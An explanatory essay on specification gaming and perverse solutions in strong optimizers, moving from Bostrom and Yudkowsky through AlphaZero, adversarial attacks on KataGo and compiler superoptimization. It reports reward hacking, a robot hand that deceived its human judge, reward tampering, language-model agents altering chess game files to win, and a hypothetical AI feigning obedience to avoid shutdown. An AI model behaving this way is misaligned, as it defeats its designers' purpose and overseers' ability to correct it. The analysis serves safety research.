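# Powerful optimizers that succeeded without specification disasters

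## The claim that strong optimization finds perverse solutions

Much of modern computing works by search, in which a program generates candidates, scores them, keeps the better ones and repeats, perhaps billions of times before anyone looks at the result. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a strong enough search, aimed at a slightly wrong goal, could end in catastrophe. Other writers on AI risk have made similar arguments. Engineers have built some very strong searches. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play at chess and Go by playing against itself, and its AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. Other systems lay out computer chips, shorten machine code or find mathematical proofs. These systems mostly produced what their makers had asked for. Whether that record counts against the older argument depends on exactly what the argument claims.

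### Terms

An *optimizer* is any process that searches many candidates (moves, programs, designs, the weights of a neural network) for ones that score highly. The *objective* is the score that the optimizer computes and maximizes. Often nobody can compute what the designers want, so they score a *proxy*, something related that can be computed, as exam marks are for learning. The *specification* is everything that defines the task for the optimizer: the objective, the actions open to it, and the environment or data it works on. A team can therefore write a flawless objective and still get the specification wrong, for example by running the search in a simulator with an error in its physics.

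*Specification gaming*, also known as reward hacking, means scoring highly in a way the designers did not intend. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe an example in the DeepMind post *Specification gaming*. The designers of a simulated robot arm wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking the block up and placing it is hard, so the arm flipped it over instead, which put the bottom face on top. Flipping the block is a *perverse solution*, one that satisfies the stated objective but defeats its purpose. It hurt nobody. A *specification disaster* is specification gaming that happens in a deployed system and does serious harm, and many amusing anecdotes fall well short of that.

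Tasks differ in how much room they leave for perverse solutions. In a *closed domain*, the designers fix the possible states, the actions and the scoring in advance, and the optimizer cannot change them. Chess is a clear example. An *open-world goal* concerns people or the physical world, where many things matter that the objective leaves out. Examples include "keep the city's traffic moving" and "make people smile", the goal Bostrom's argument starts with.

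### From conceivable to expected

Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI satisfies its final goal in a way that "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal", a definition quoted in Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*. The philosopher John Danaher, summarizing Bostrom's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), describes an AI given the goal of making people smile. The programmers have jokes in mind, but the AI paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin, which is far more efficient. When they forbid direct interference with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. When they change the goal from smiles to happiness, it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

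Bostrom grants that a machine this clever might know what its programmers meant. But he argues that it would still pursue the goal they wrote down, and would use this knowledge only as a means to that goal, for instance to appear obedient until nobody could switch it off.

The smile story alone shows only that one can imagine such a failure. Bostrom draws a broader conclusion, summarized in *Superintelligence 12*, the notes for an online reading group on his book, as a warning that even a goal that looks good may have perverse instantiations nobody has noticed. In Danaher's reconstruction of the argument, people's habits of mind screen out bizarre methods before they consider them, and a machine may lack those habits. This argument from the limits of human foresight makes perverse solutions hard to rule out, but it doesn't show how often they would occur.

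The AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early attempt to fill that gap with his parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. It describes an imaginary device that steers events toward whichever future scores highest on the user's function. The device has a Regret Button as a safety feature, and any future in which the user presses it gets a huge negative score. When the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him before he can press it. That future gets an excellent score because the button was never pressed.

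Yudkowsky later gave the general version in *Edge instantiation*, a wiki page he last edited in March 2016. Its main example goes back to an exchange with Bill Hibbard, who had proposed training an AI to make humans smile by having it learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky answered that such a system would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. They would be tiny because smaller faces use less matter each, so the plan with the smallest faces produces the most smiles. If the instruction were merely vague and the machine picked at random among everything that counts as a smile, the result might well be ordinary, but a maximizer picks the option that scores highest. Yudkowsky claims there is a "systematic tendency" for that option to lie at an extreme edge of the space of solutions, where human intuitions about smiles no longer apply.

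Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had described the mechanism two years earlier in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that a system optimizing a function of *n* variables, where the objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad. The qualifier "often" matters, because optimizing the score doesn't require changing a variable that has no effect on it.

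According to this argument, a strong enough search makes perverse solutions expected rather than merely conceivable. A weak optimizer may miss a strange, high-scoring solution and settle on an ordinary one, but a stronger optimizer searches more of the space and finds it. Krakovna and colleagues, writing from the engineering side, likewise argue that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted. On this view, mistakes in the specification do more harm as algorithms improve.

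Yudkowsky also expected the obvious repairs to fail, and he works through several using the example of an AI told to fill a cauldron with water. If more water scores higher, the AI floods the workplace. If it is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it moves less than that to build other machines, which do the flooding. If the score is instead 1 when the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, the AI can still raise its probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building extra machines to refill the cauldron in case something goes wrong. Even an AI that accepts any plan with an expected score above 0.999 has no reason to reject flooding the workplace, because that plan also meets the threshold.

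These are thought experiments, and *Edge instantiation* presents it as a hypothesis that the problem is real and resists simple patches, though it may be solvable. The page also includes an exception that its critics could emphasize more. Yudkowsky says that if what people valued were simple enough to write down in full, the most extreme strategy would be the one they wanted. The goal of winning at chess is about that simple.

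### Ten units

For example, suppose someone has ten units of a resource to split between two uses, *a* and *b*. The true value of a split is √*a* + √*b*, so each additional unit of either is worth less than the one before. At the start, *a* has 2 units, *b* has 5, and 3 are unspent. An optimizer then searches for improvements, but its objective is only √*a* because someone left *b* out.

| Stage | *a* | *b* | Objective (√*a*) | True value (√*a* + √*b*) |
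|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 5 | 1.41 | 3.65 |
| Spare units spent | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Two units taken from *b* | 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| Four taken | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| All taken | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At first, the objective and the true value rise together. The search spends the 3 idle units on *a*, and the true value climbs from 3.65 to 4.47. This is the best possible split, because with all ten units in use, the square of the true value is 10 + 2√(*ab*), which is largest when *a* and *b* are equal. A search that scored the true value would stop here. The search for √*a* continues, because *b* still holds units that *a* could use. The early transfers lower the true value only slightly, but the last one lowers it by 0.84 while raising the objective by only 0.16. The search ends at (10, 0), where the true value is 3.16, lower than before the search began.

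The harm depended on four conditions: the objective omitted something of value, the omitted thing competed with the score for a common resource, the optimizer could get at it, and the search went on long enough. If any one of these is missing, the harm goes away. If *b*'s five units are locked, the flawed objective leads to (5, 5) and nobody learns that it was flawed. The same happens if the search is too weak to do more than spend idle units. Setting a minimum for *b* helps only if the minimum is high enough, because the search reduces *b* to exactly that level. With a minimum of 1 unit, the search stops at (9, 1), which is still better than the start. With a minimum of 0.2, it ends at a value of about 3.58, which is below the start again.

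At (5, 5), the flawed objective and the correct one have led to the same place, so a tester who looked only at the outcome could not tell them apart.

### Garfinkel's objections

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, at first found the classic AI risk arguments quite convincing, but later found them less so. He explained why in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He objected partly that so much rested on one book, some essays, and thought experiments built on loose notions such as "optimization power". He also had more specific objections, two of which bear directly on perverse solutions.

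Garfinkel thinks the proportion of possible designs that are harmful is a poor guide to how a technology will turn out. Some of the pessimism about AI goals rests on such proportions. Danaher's summary for the IEET includes Yudkowsky's thesis that value is fragile: designs that clash with human interests vastly outnumber designs that suit them, so a near miss is no better than a phone number with one wrong digit. Garfinkel points out that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, because only one combination has them all shut, yet nobody concludes that airlines will fly with open windows. Similarly, most possible buildings have holes in the floor, and most of the preferences a person could have about the atoms in a room would require tearing the furniture to pieces, yet people don't want that. He would look instead at the process that produces the artifact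 and whether it tends toward benign designs.

Garfinkel used the windows example against a related idea, that almost any goal would lead an AI to seek power, but it is an equally good argument against the fragility thesis. It is a much weaker argument against Russell, whose remark describes how a search behaves rather than counting possible designs. A search that scores √*a* moves toward *b* = 0. The aeroplane is safe because its builders want the windows shut and can see when they are open, so the objection is strong only where designers can see what the objective leaves out.

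Garfinkel's other objection is that giving a system its goals is entangled with making it capable, whereas the classic stories tend to have engineers build a powerful mind first and give it a goal afterwards. His counterexample is a robot for cleaning houses. If its developers reward it only for removing dust and leave out everything else a householder cares about, the robot will be bad at cleaning houses, rather than a brilliant cleaner with a sinister aim. They have to solve the problem of the goal to make the robot any good, and until they do they have nothing worth scaling up. Lempel and colleagues add his observation that machine learning already produces nuanced behaviour that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognizing faces or flying helicopters, so it may be able to learn human preferences too.

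He also expects progress to be fairly gradual, which would give people time to notice small failures in less important systems before important ones can fail in large ways.

Garfinkel concedes that developers might get the goal right enough that the system looks fine at first, and discover the remaining error only later. This is the (5, 5) problem again, and Yudkowsky had built his case on it. In *Edge instantiation* he describes a system that can make people happy only by ordinary means, and so appears to work as intended, until it becomes capable enough to use extreme ones. He adds that early failures would look easy to patch, and that developers who learned from them would wrongly believe they had dealt with the whole class. Garfinkel and Yudkowsky, neither of whom had much data, largely agree about what the early evidence would look like but disagree about how much anyone may infer from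 it.

### Move 37 and the Lego block

The DeepMind post is less apocalyptic. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming, many of them oddities from simulators, and they begin by observing that these are good news from one point of view. Someone testing a learning algorithm wants to know whether it can maximize its score, and an algorithm that finds a loophole has passed that test, so the fault lies in the specification.

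For contrast, they take Move 37, which AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished human experts and turned out to be pivotal. They see the same ingenuity in Move 37 and the flipped block. Whether that ingenuity produces a welcome novelty or gaming depends on whether the specification is right.

This answers Wolf-Brenner's later complaint that if a perverse instantiation is a goal achieved by unintended means, as Bostrom defines it, then AlphaGo's Move 37 absurdly qualifies. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play the move at one in 10,000. Its programmers certainly did not intend it, and they could hardly have intended the result of a search before running it. Wolf-Brenner suspects that "unintended" has been used to mean "unanticipated". That seems right, and it is a good reason to define a perverse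 solution by whether it defeats the purpose of the task, however surprising the method. Under that definition, Move 37 is not perverse, because its purpose was to win the game and it helped do so.

Still, if the only sign of a right specification is that people liked the result, then saying that right specifications give good results is nearly circular. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that surprising solutions lie on a spectrum and that they have no objective way to sort the desirable from the undesirable. To explain the good results, we need features of the task that an observer could check before the optimizer runs.

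According to the post, specifying even a simple outcome takes more conditions than one would guess. For the Lego task, the designers would have had to say that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. Learning the reward from human judgments avoids some of this difficulty, since people often recognize success more easily than they can define it. But it creates another problem. In one experiment, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the human judge thought it had grasped the object. Designers also make assumptions without noticing. The designers of a traffic-routing system might assume that the routing software has no bugs, and a clever enough optimizer could find one.

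For judging the successes, the post's most useful distinction is between optimizers whose actions can alter the specification itself and those whose actions cannot. Designers commonly assume that they cannot. That is true in a sandboxed simulator but false in the world, because every objective has some physical form, whether a number on a computer or a preference in somebody's head. The traffic system can score well by giving good directions or by nudging people toward destinations that are easier to reach. The post calls the second strategy reward tampering. Chess has no equivalent, because no sequence of legal moves changes what counts as checkmate.

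A list of 60 failures doesn't show how common failure is, just as a list of plane crashes doesn't show how safe it is to fly. Estimating the failure rate also requires the searches that went well, with the same details recorded for each. Four questions cover those details.

The scored objective may have been what people wanted, such as a won game, or a proxy that diverges from it under strong optimization, as √*a* did.

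What could the optimizer touch? This question covers the actions open to it and anything it could reach by accident, including the scoring. It also covers any *safety envelope* (hard limits on what its outputs may do, enforced outside the optimizer), such as the lock on *b*.

Cases differ in who or what checks the optimizer's output. Sometimes a *verifier*, a separate procedure such as a test suite or a proof checker, accepts or rejects each candidate. Sometimes a person judges the output and can be fooled, for example by a robot hand placed so that it only appears to grasp an object. Sometimes the output is used without being checked first.

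A system can do very well on typical inputs but badly on the inputs hardest for it. Its performance on those inputs is its *worst-case performance*, and a success reported as an average may hide failures there.

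## AlphaZero and the simple strategies that beat Go programs built like it

Winning a board game is one of the few goals that people can specify completely, so under Yudkowsky's exception it should be safe to have a strong optimizer pursue it. The exception held for AlphaZero, its best-known test. Other programs with the same design now play Go far better than nearly any human. Yet researchers have found strategies that repeatedly beat these programs but are otherwise so weak that an amateur can defeat them.

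AlphaZero grew out of AlphaGo, which learned partly from records of human games and beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. Experts had thought that level of play was at least ten years away (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*). DeepMind then built AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, and extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) to create AlphaZero.

### How AlphaZero learns

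In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero the rules of each game and no other knowledge of it. The rules determine which moves are legal, what position follows each move and who has won at the end, so a program that has them has a perfect simulator. A simulated robot can exploit an error in the simulated friction, but simulated chess has no such errors because it follows the same rules as real chess.

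AlphaZero's only reward is the final result, *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It gets no reward for capturing a queen or controlling the centre. Conventional chess programs did score such things. Stockfish, the open-source program that won a leading computer championship in 2016, judged positions by material, pawn structure, king safety and many other features that people had designed and weighted. AlphaZero uses none of these proxies for winning.

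AlphaZero instead uses a neural network with two outputs. Given a position *s*, the network produces a policy **p**, which is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and a value *v*, which is a single number estimating the eventual result. At the start, the network's parameters are random, so both outputs are useless.

The network alone does not choose the moves. AlphaZero runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time:

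1. Starting from the current position, the search follows moves down the tree. At each step it favours moves that have a high probability in **p**, that have led to good values so far, and that it has seldom tried.
2. When it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and asks the network for its **p** and *v*.
3. It carries *v* back up the path and updates the average value of each move along the way.

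One such pass is a *visit*, and visits per move are the usual measure of search effort. When the visits run out, each move's share of them becomes its probability in a new set, **π**. These probabilities are usually better than **p**, because the search can reveal that an attractive move fails three moves later.

AlphaZero then plays whole games against itself, with the search choosing for both sides. Every position in a finished game supplies two lessons, what the search preferred and who won. Training adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to reduce the loss

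*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term penalizes a wrong forecast of the result. The second penalizes a policy that differs from the search's choices, and the third keeps the parameters small. Suppose that in a position with three legal moves the network gives **p** = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and *v* = 0.2. The search puts most of its visits on the second move, giving **π** = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and the side to move goes on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the second is about 1.24. Training lowers both a little by raising the network's value estimate for positions like this one and shifting probability from the first move to the second.

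The improved network makes the next search better, and the better search gives the network a better example to copy. David Wu, who wrote the Go program KataGo on the same principle, says the network keeps learning from a stronger player, which is the network itself plus search (Go Magic, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, edited from his interview on the *All Things Go* podcast).

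For each game, Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, using 5,000 of Google's specialized chips to generate games. In chess, it overtook Stockfish after four hours. Once trained, AlphaZero played Stockfish 100 times at one minute per move, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It also beat the shogi champion program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws, and a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

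AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. A strong optimizer therefore doesn't have to examine the most candidates when it acts. AlphaZero had done most of its searching earlier, during self-play, and its network had learned from the results which moves were worth examining.

### Why AlphaZero had nothing to game

Since no legal move changes what counts as a win, AlphaZero can collect its +1 only by winning, which is what the designers wanted. (Language-model agents told to win at chess have sometimes had access to the computer's files as well, and have altered the files that held the game.)

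Chess is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The two sides in self-play therefore had nothing to gain by cooperating, even though the same network played both. If Silver and colleagues had rewarded both players for long games, for example, two copies of the network could have learned to shuffle their pieces forever instead of trying to win.

Training doesn't push the network to steer games into dull positions with obvious outcomes, even though this could lower the loss by making results easier to forecast. Each update treats the finished games as fixed data and changes only the forecasts and move probabilities. The search selects the moves, and it is designed to find winning ones.

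All this holds for the rules as the programmers wrote them. The gap comes back if the coded rules differ from the game people think they are playing, as they do in Go.

### What "win" leaves out

Even a correct objective can omit things that people care about a little. In Go, a win by half a point earns the same reward as a win by fifty, so a program that is ahead will give up ten points to raise its chance of winning from 99.0% to 99.1%. AlphaGo and its descendants became known for such moves, which look careless. The moves don't endanger the result, but they are a nuisance to students who use the program to learn the best move.

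This is a very small-scale version of the ten-units example, with the margin of victory in place of *b*. The SAI (Sensible Artificial Intelligence) project dealt with the problem by modelling the score. Its network estimates how the chance of winning would change if one side received a bonus of any number of points. From that curve the program can calculate who is ahead and by how much, and its developers can set it to favour moves that win by more.

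Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, was slow to finish endgames it had already won. Many moves kept the estimated value close to 1, and the program kept playing such moves when it could have given checkmate. The objective did not reward faster wins, though they would not have conflicted with it. The developers added a third output to the network, an estimate of the number of moves left, and the search uses it to prefer shorter wins.

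In both cases users could see what was wrong, and a modest addition to the program fixed it. Neither case defeated the purpose of the game, so neither counts as a perverse solution.

It is harder to establish whether these programs play as the objective requires in every position. Matches show only how a program does against the opponents it met. A complete answer would require knowing perfect play, and Wu said in the podcast interview that nobody has rigorously solved Go on boards larger than 5×5, or possibly 5×6. The standard board is 19×19. When he set KataGo to analyse the 9×9 board, it kept changing its evaluations and finding refutations of its own lines. Even after he had spent months training a version for that size, many side variations showed a winning chance of around 70%, whereas a solved position could only show a certain win, a certain loss or exact equality.

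### An opponent trained to find the flaw

No one can check every Go position, but researchers can search for positions that a program plays badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They targeted KataGo because it was the strongest Go program available to the public, and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Its training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single Nvidia V100 processor.

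Their method, *victim-play*, is a variation on self-play. An adversary with a randomly initialized network plays thousands of games against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim, and learns only from its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. In its tree search, a normal program predicts its opponent's moves with its own network. The adversary uses KataGo's network instead, so it explores the replies KataGo is likely to make. An untrained adversary would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn slowly, so training starts against early, weak versions of KataGo and moves on to stronger ones as the adversary's results improve.

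On the board, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. It can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot see its parameters.

The researchers looked for, and twice found, a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats good human players, and ordinary humans beat the adversary. Beating KataGo alone would not have shown a flaw, because they might just have built a better Go player.

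Their first adversary wins by getting KataGo to pass too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree which stranded stones are dead, remove them and count territory. Computers generally use the Tromp–Taylor rules, which need no agreement. Every stone still on the board counts as alive, and an empty region belongs to a player only if it touches no enemy stones. The adversary secures one corner and scatters some hopeless stones through the large area that KataGo controls. KataGo, running without search, passes. The adversary passes too, and KataGo gets no points for the empty regions that the scattered stones touch.

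This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wu had trained KataGo under Tromp–Taylor rules, and it could have won under them by playing on and capturing the stray stones, so it blundered by its own objective. Many Go players would still call the losses a technicality, since KataGo had won those games by human conventions. They would have a point, because the trick exploits a difference between the coded rules and the game people play.

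Wang and colleagues patched KataGo by hand, barring it from passing until its only remaining moves were inside its own secure territory. The patched program was about as strong as before, and the pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against it. They then ran victim-play again on the patched version.

### The ring

Understanding the second adversary requires a few more of the rules of Go. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The opponent captures a whole group by filling the last empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

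The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group that forms a ring around some of the adversary's stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points. A human amateur would notice the danger and respond. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and that figure often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring, when it is too late to save it.

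KataGo loses less often when it searches more, but it still loses most games. Without search, the patched KataGo lost all 1,048 games. With 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans, the unpatched version lost 97.3% of 1,000 games and the patched version lost 95.7% of 1,052. KataGo lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits and 72% of 50 with ten million, where a single move takes over an hour on good home hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits per move throughout, and more visits did not improve its results. Training it took 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

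Timbers and colleagues had meanwhile tried a similar attack on a private replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the attack won 90% of games when the replica did not search, and 65% when it searched with 800 visits.

Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. With no further training, the ring adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Even these low win rates are notable because the adversary loses to amateurs and its search was predicting KataGo's moves rather than those of the program it was playing.

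Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert Go player, did far better after studying the adversary's games and learning to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, SAI and FineArt, a Chinese program.

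Nobody is quite sure why the ring causes such trouble. In the podcast interview, Wu, KataGo's developer, attributes it to the rules of thumb that networks learn for telling when a group is safe, such as judging an eye by how many of the points diagonal to it the opponent holds. These work for ordinary groups but fail for a group that joins up with itself. Human beginners also find such shapes confusing, but they usually get the idea after one explanation, whereas the network seems to need huge numbers of examples, and self-play provides very few. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later attempts to defend KataGo, Wu adds that rings vary in size, in the eyes they contain and in the state of the stones inside them, and that what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well to all these combinations.

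### Three defences

In December 2022 the KataGo project began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor-days against the improved networks. It still made rings, though in a slightly different way, and won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

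Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested defences more systematically in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They thought Go favoured the defence because the programs are far better than humans on average, an attacker has few possible moves, and the main attack was already known. They wanted a program that doesn't make blunders a human would avoid and that no adversary trained with little compute can reliably beat.

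The first defence was the one already in use, training KataGo on ring positions. By the end of 2023, KataGo had had over twice as much of this training as the network that Wang and colleagues had broken. New adversaries still beat it, one of them without using a ring. This "gift" attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would repeat an earlier board position. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one in return, but the rule forbids the recapture. KataGo's developer found that changing the superko rule did not change the network's raw outputs in these positions. The network seems to have learned to ignore the rule because it hardly ever matters in real games and the same shape is usually harmless. In February 2024 the project added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training, but Tseng and colleagues broke the resulting network too, with a larger, oblong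 ring.

For their second defence, they trained the 2022 version of KataGo against the adversary until it stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play. With a little search, the final KataGo beat every adversary it had trained against. It did not beat the next one, a ninth adversary that took 26% as much training as KataGo had. Another new adversary, which leaves many of its stones one move from capture (in *atari*), took less than 5% as much training and did very well when KataGo's search was limited.

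For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of network. All the vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods and combine the results, so perhaps they have trouble detecting that a long chain of stones closes on itself. The researchers trained a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and it reached about the level of top professionals. It also lost to the ring strategy. Even the original adversary, which had never played against such a network, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits.

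| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring and gift positions in training (May 2024) | Oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Atari ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Atari ring | 4,096 | 4% |
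| Nine-round arms race | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues did find that the defended programs generally took more computing to beat, and the atari attack stalled at 4% when the defender searched harder. Having ruled out the convolutional network as the cause of the weakness, they suspect self-play. A program whose only opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way may keep making a mistake because neither side ever punishes it.

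Later work has reduced this weakness but not eliminated it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that mixes transformer layers with conventional ones. On 24 games that the original ring adversary had played against KataGo, the estimated chance of a successful attack fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. That is a good result, but defenders have always managed to stop old attacks. The other defences failed against new adversaries trained to beat the defended program.

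KataGo moved to transformer networks in the summer of 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, says they misread complicated fights less often. That is encouraging, but it concerns ordinary games. Wu says in the podcast interview that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that the underlying research problem remains unsolved. He expects that some large enough ring, with the right combination of surrounding details, will still fool it.

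### What kind of failure this is

KataGo's objective was right, but training failed to satisfy it in rare positions. When KataGo loses a ring of stones, it loses the game and does badly by the score its training was meant to maximize, so it is not gaming its objective. The failure also differs from goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in unfamiliar circumstances, because KataGo pursues the right goal but plays these positions incompetently.

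Rewording the reward would not have helped, because "win" was already the correct goal. There is still some merit in calling the failure a specification problem, because the specification includes the training data, and KataGo's data came almost entirely from one kind of opponent. Self-play rewards a program for beating itself, which is only a proxy for beating other opponents. In theory, idealized forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training stops far short of that.

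The two kinds of failure also respond differently to more optimization. With a flawed objective such as √*a*, a longer search makes the true outcome worse. With more search, however, KataGo does better against the ring adversary, winning 3% of games at 4,096 visits and 28% at ten million. More self-play helps less reliably. When Wang and colleagues tried the attack on older versions of KataGo, it worked against one from about a quarter of the way through training but failed against an even earlier, weaker one. KataGo had picked up a new weakness while becoming much better at Go on average.

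An optimist about AI risk can fairly say that none of this harmed anyone. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a sparring partner and analyst since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had come across either exploit. KataGo remains formidable in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in a match covered by the Hong Kong news service 信報財經新聞 in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). He started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth a lead of 18.5 points and an estimated 99% chance of winning. The deciding game was a quiet contest over territory, in which he had five hours to think and KataGo had to reply within 20 seconds. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he received the handicap because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

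Defending against any known attack takes relatively little computing. In the nine-round arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, especially if someone finds a quicker way to generate them. But a published program doesn't change while its attackers keep training, and in each of the team's experiments the attacker, which trained last, found a way to beat the defense.

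They conclude that robustness will probably be harder to achieve in more open-ended settings than Go. That seems right for systems with determined opponents, such as fraud detectors, but it applies less to tasks where nobody profits from finding the worst case, such as making predictions from protein sequences. But an optimizer scored by another neural network will search for inputs that the network overrates, even if nobody intends it to. KataGo's value output was above 99% for most of the games it lost to the ring, and an optimizer maximizing that number would have treated those positions as successes.

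## Compilers, sorting routines and GPU code

Making a program faster without changing what it does is nearly as exact a goal as winning at Go. Unlike in Go, engineers can sometimes prove that a short program is right on every input, which leaves no rare cases like KataGo's rings for an opponent to find.

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. It may reorder, merge or delete instructions as long as it preserves the program's defined behaviour, meaning whatever the language standard specifies that the source code does. Ordinary compilers improve code with predefined small rewrites, such as replacing a multiplication by two with a faster shift. A *superoptimizer* instead searches for the shortest or fastest program equivalent to a given one.

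### From exhaustive search to STOKE

In *Superoptimizer* (1987), Massalin tried every program of one instruction, then every program of two, and so on until one matched the original. One test case was a function that returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. An ordinary compiler turned it into nine instructions, while the search found a four-instruction version with no comparisons or jumps. Like Move 37, this solution was surprising but still did what was wanted. Its first instruction doubles the number, which puts the sign in the processor's carry bit, and the other three use carries to compute the answer.

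Massalin's first version proved equivalence by comparing Boolean formulas. It checked about 40 programs a second, too slow to search programs longer than three instructions. Running quick tests on sample inputs raised the rate to 50,000 a second. For the sign function, the tests used −1000, 0 and 456 first, then every integer from −1024 to 1024. Massalin inspected the surviving programs by hand and had yet to find an incorrect one. Searching for the shortest program probably helped, because a program that memorized 2,000 answers would be far longer than one that computed them.

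Exhaustive search becomes hopeless beyond a dozen or so instructions, so Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, replaced it with a random one. Their program, STOKE, gives each candidate rewrite *R* of a target program *T* a cost, which it tries to minimize:

*c*(*R*; *T*) = eq(*R*; *T*) + perf(*R*; *T*)

The correctness term, eq, is zero only if the two programs are equivalent. The speed term, perf, estimates running time from the average delay of each instruction.

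At each step, STOKE makes a random change to the candidate program. It may alter an instruction's operation or one of its operands, swap two instructions, or replace or delete one. It keeps any change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by Δ, STOKE still keeps it with probability e^(−0.1Δ), which is about 37% for an increase of 10 and under 1% for an increase of 50. This lets the search pass through slightly broken programs to reach better ones.

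The theorem prover that establishes equivalence handled fewer than 100 candidates a second, while STOKE could run almost 500,000 tests in that time. During the search, eq is therefore a proxy that counts the wrong bits in the candidate's output on 32 test inputs and adds penalties for crashes. Only a candidate with every bit right goes to the prover, which looks for a starting state on which the candidate and the original program differ. If no such state exists, the two are equivalent. If the prover finds one, STOKE adds it to the tests so that eq can catch the error in later candidates.

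STOKE's best-known result is a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library. STOKE's version has 11 instructions, runs 1.6 times as fast as the output of the compiler gcc at full optimization, and slightly beats an expert's handwritten code.

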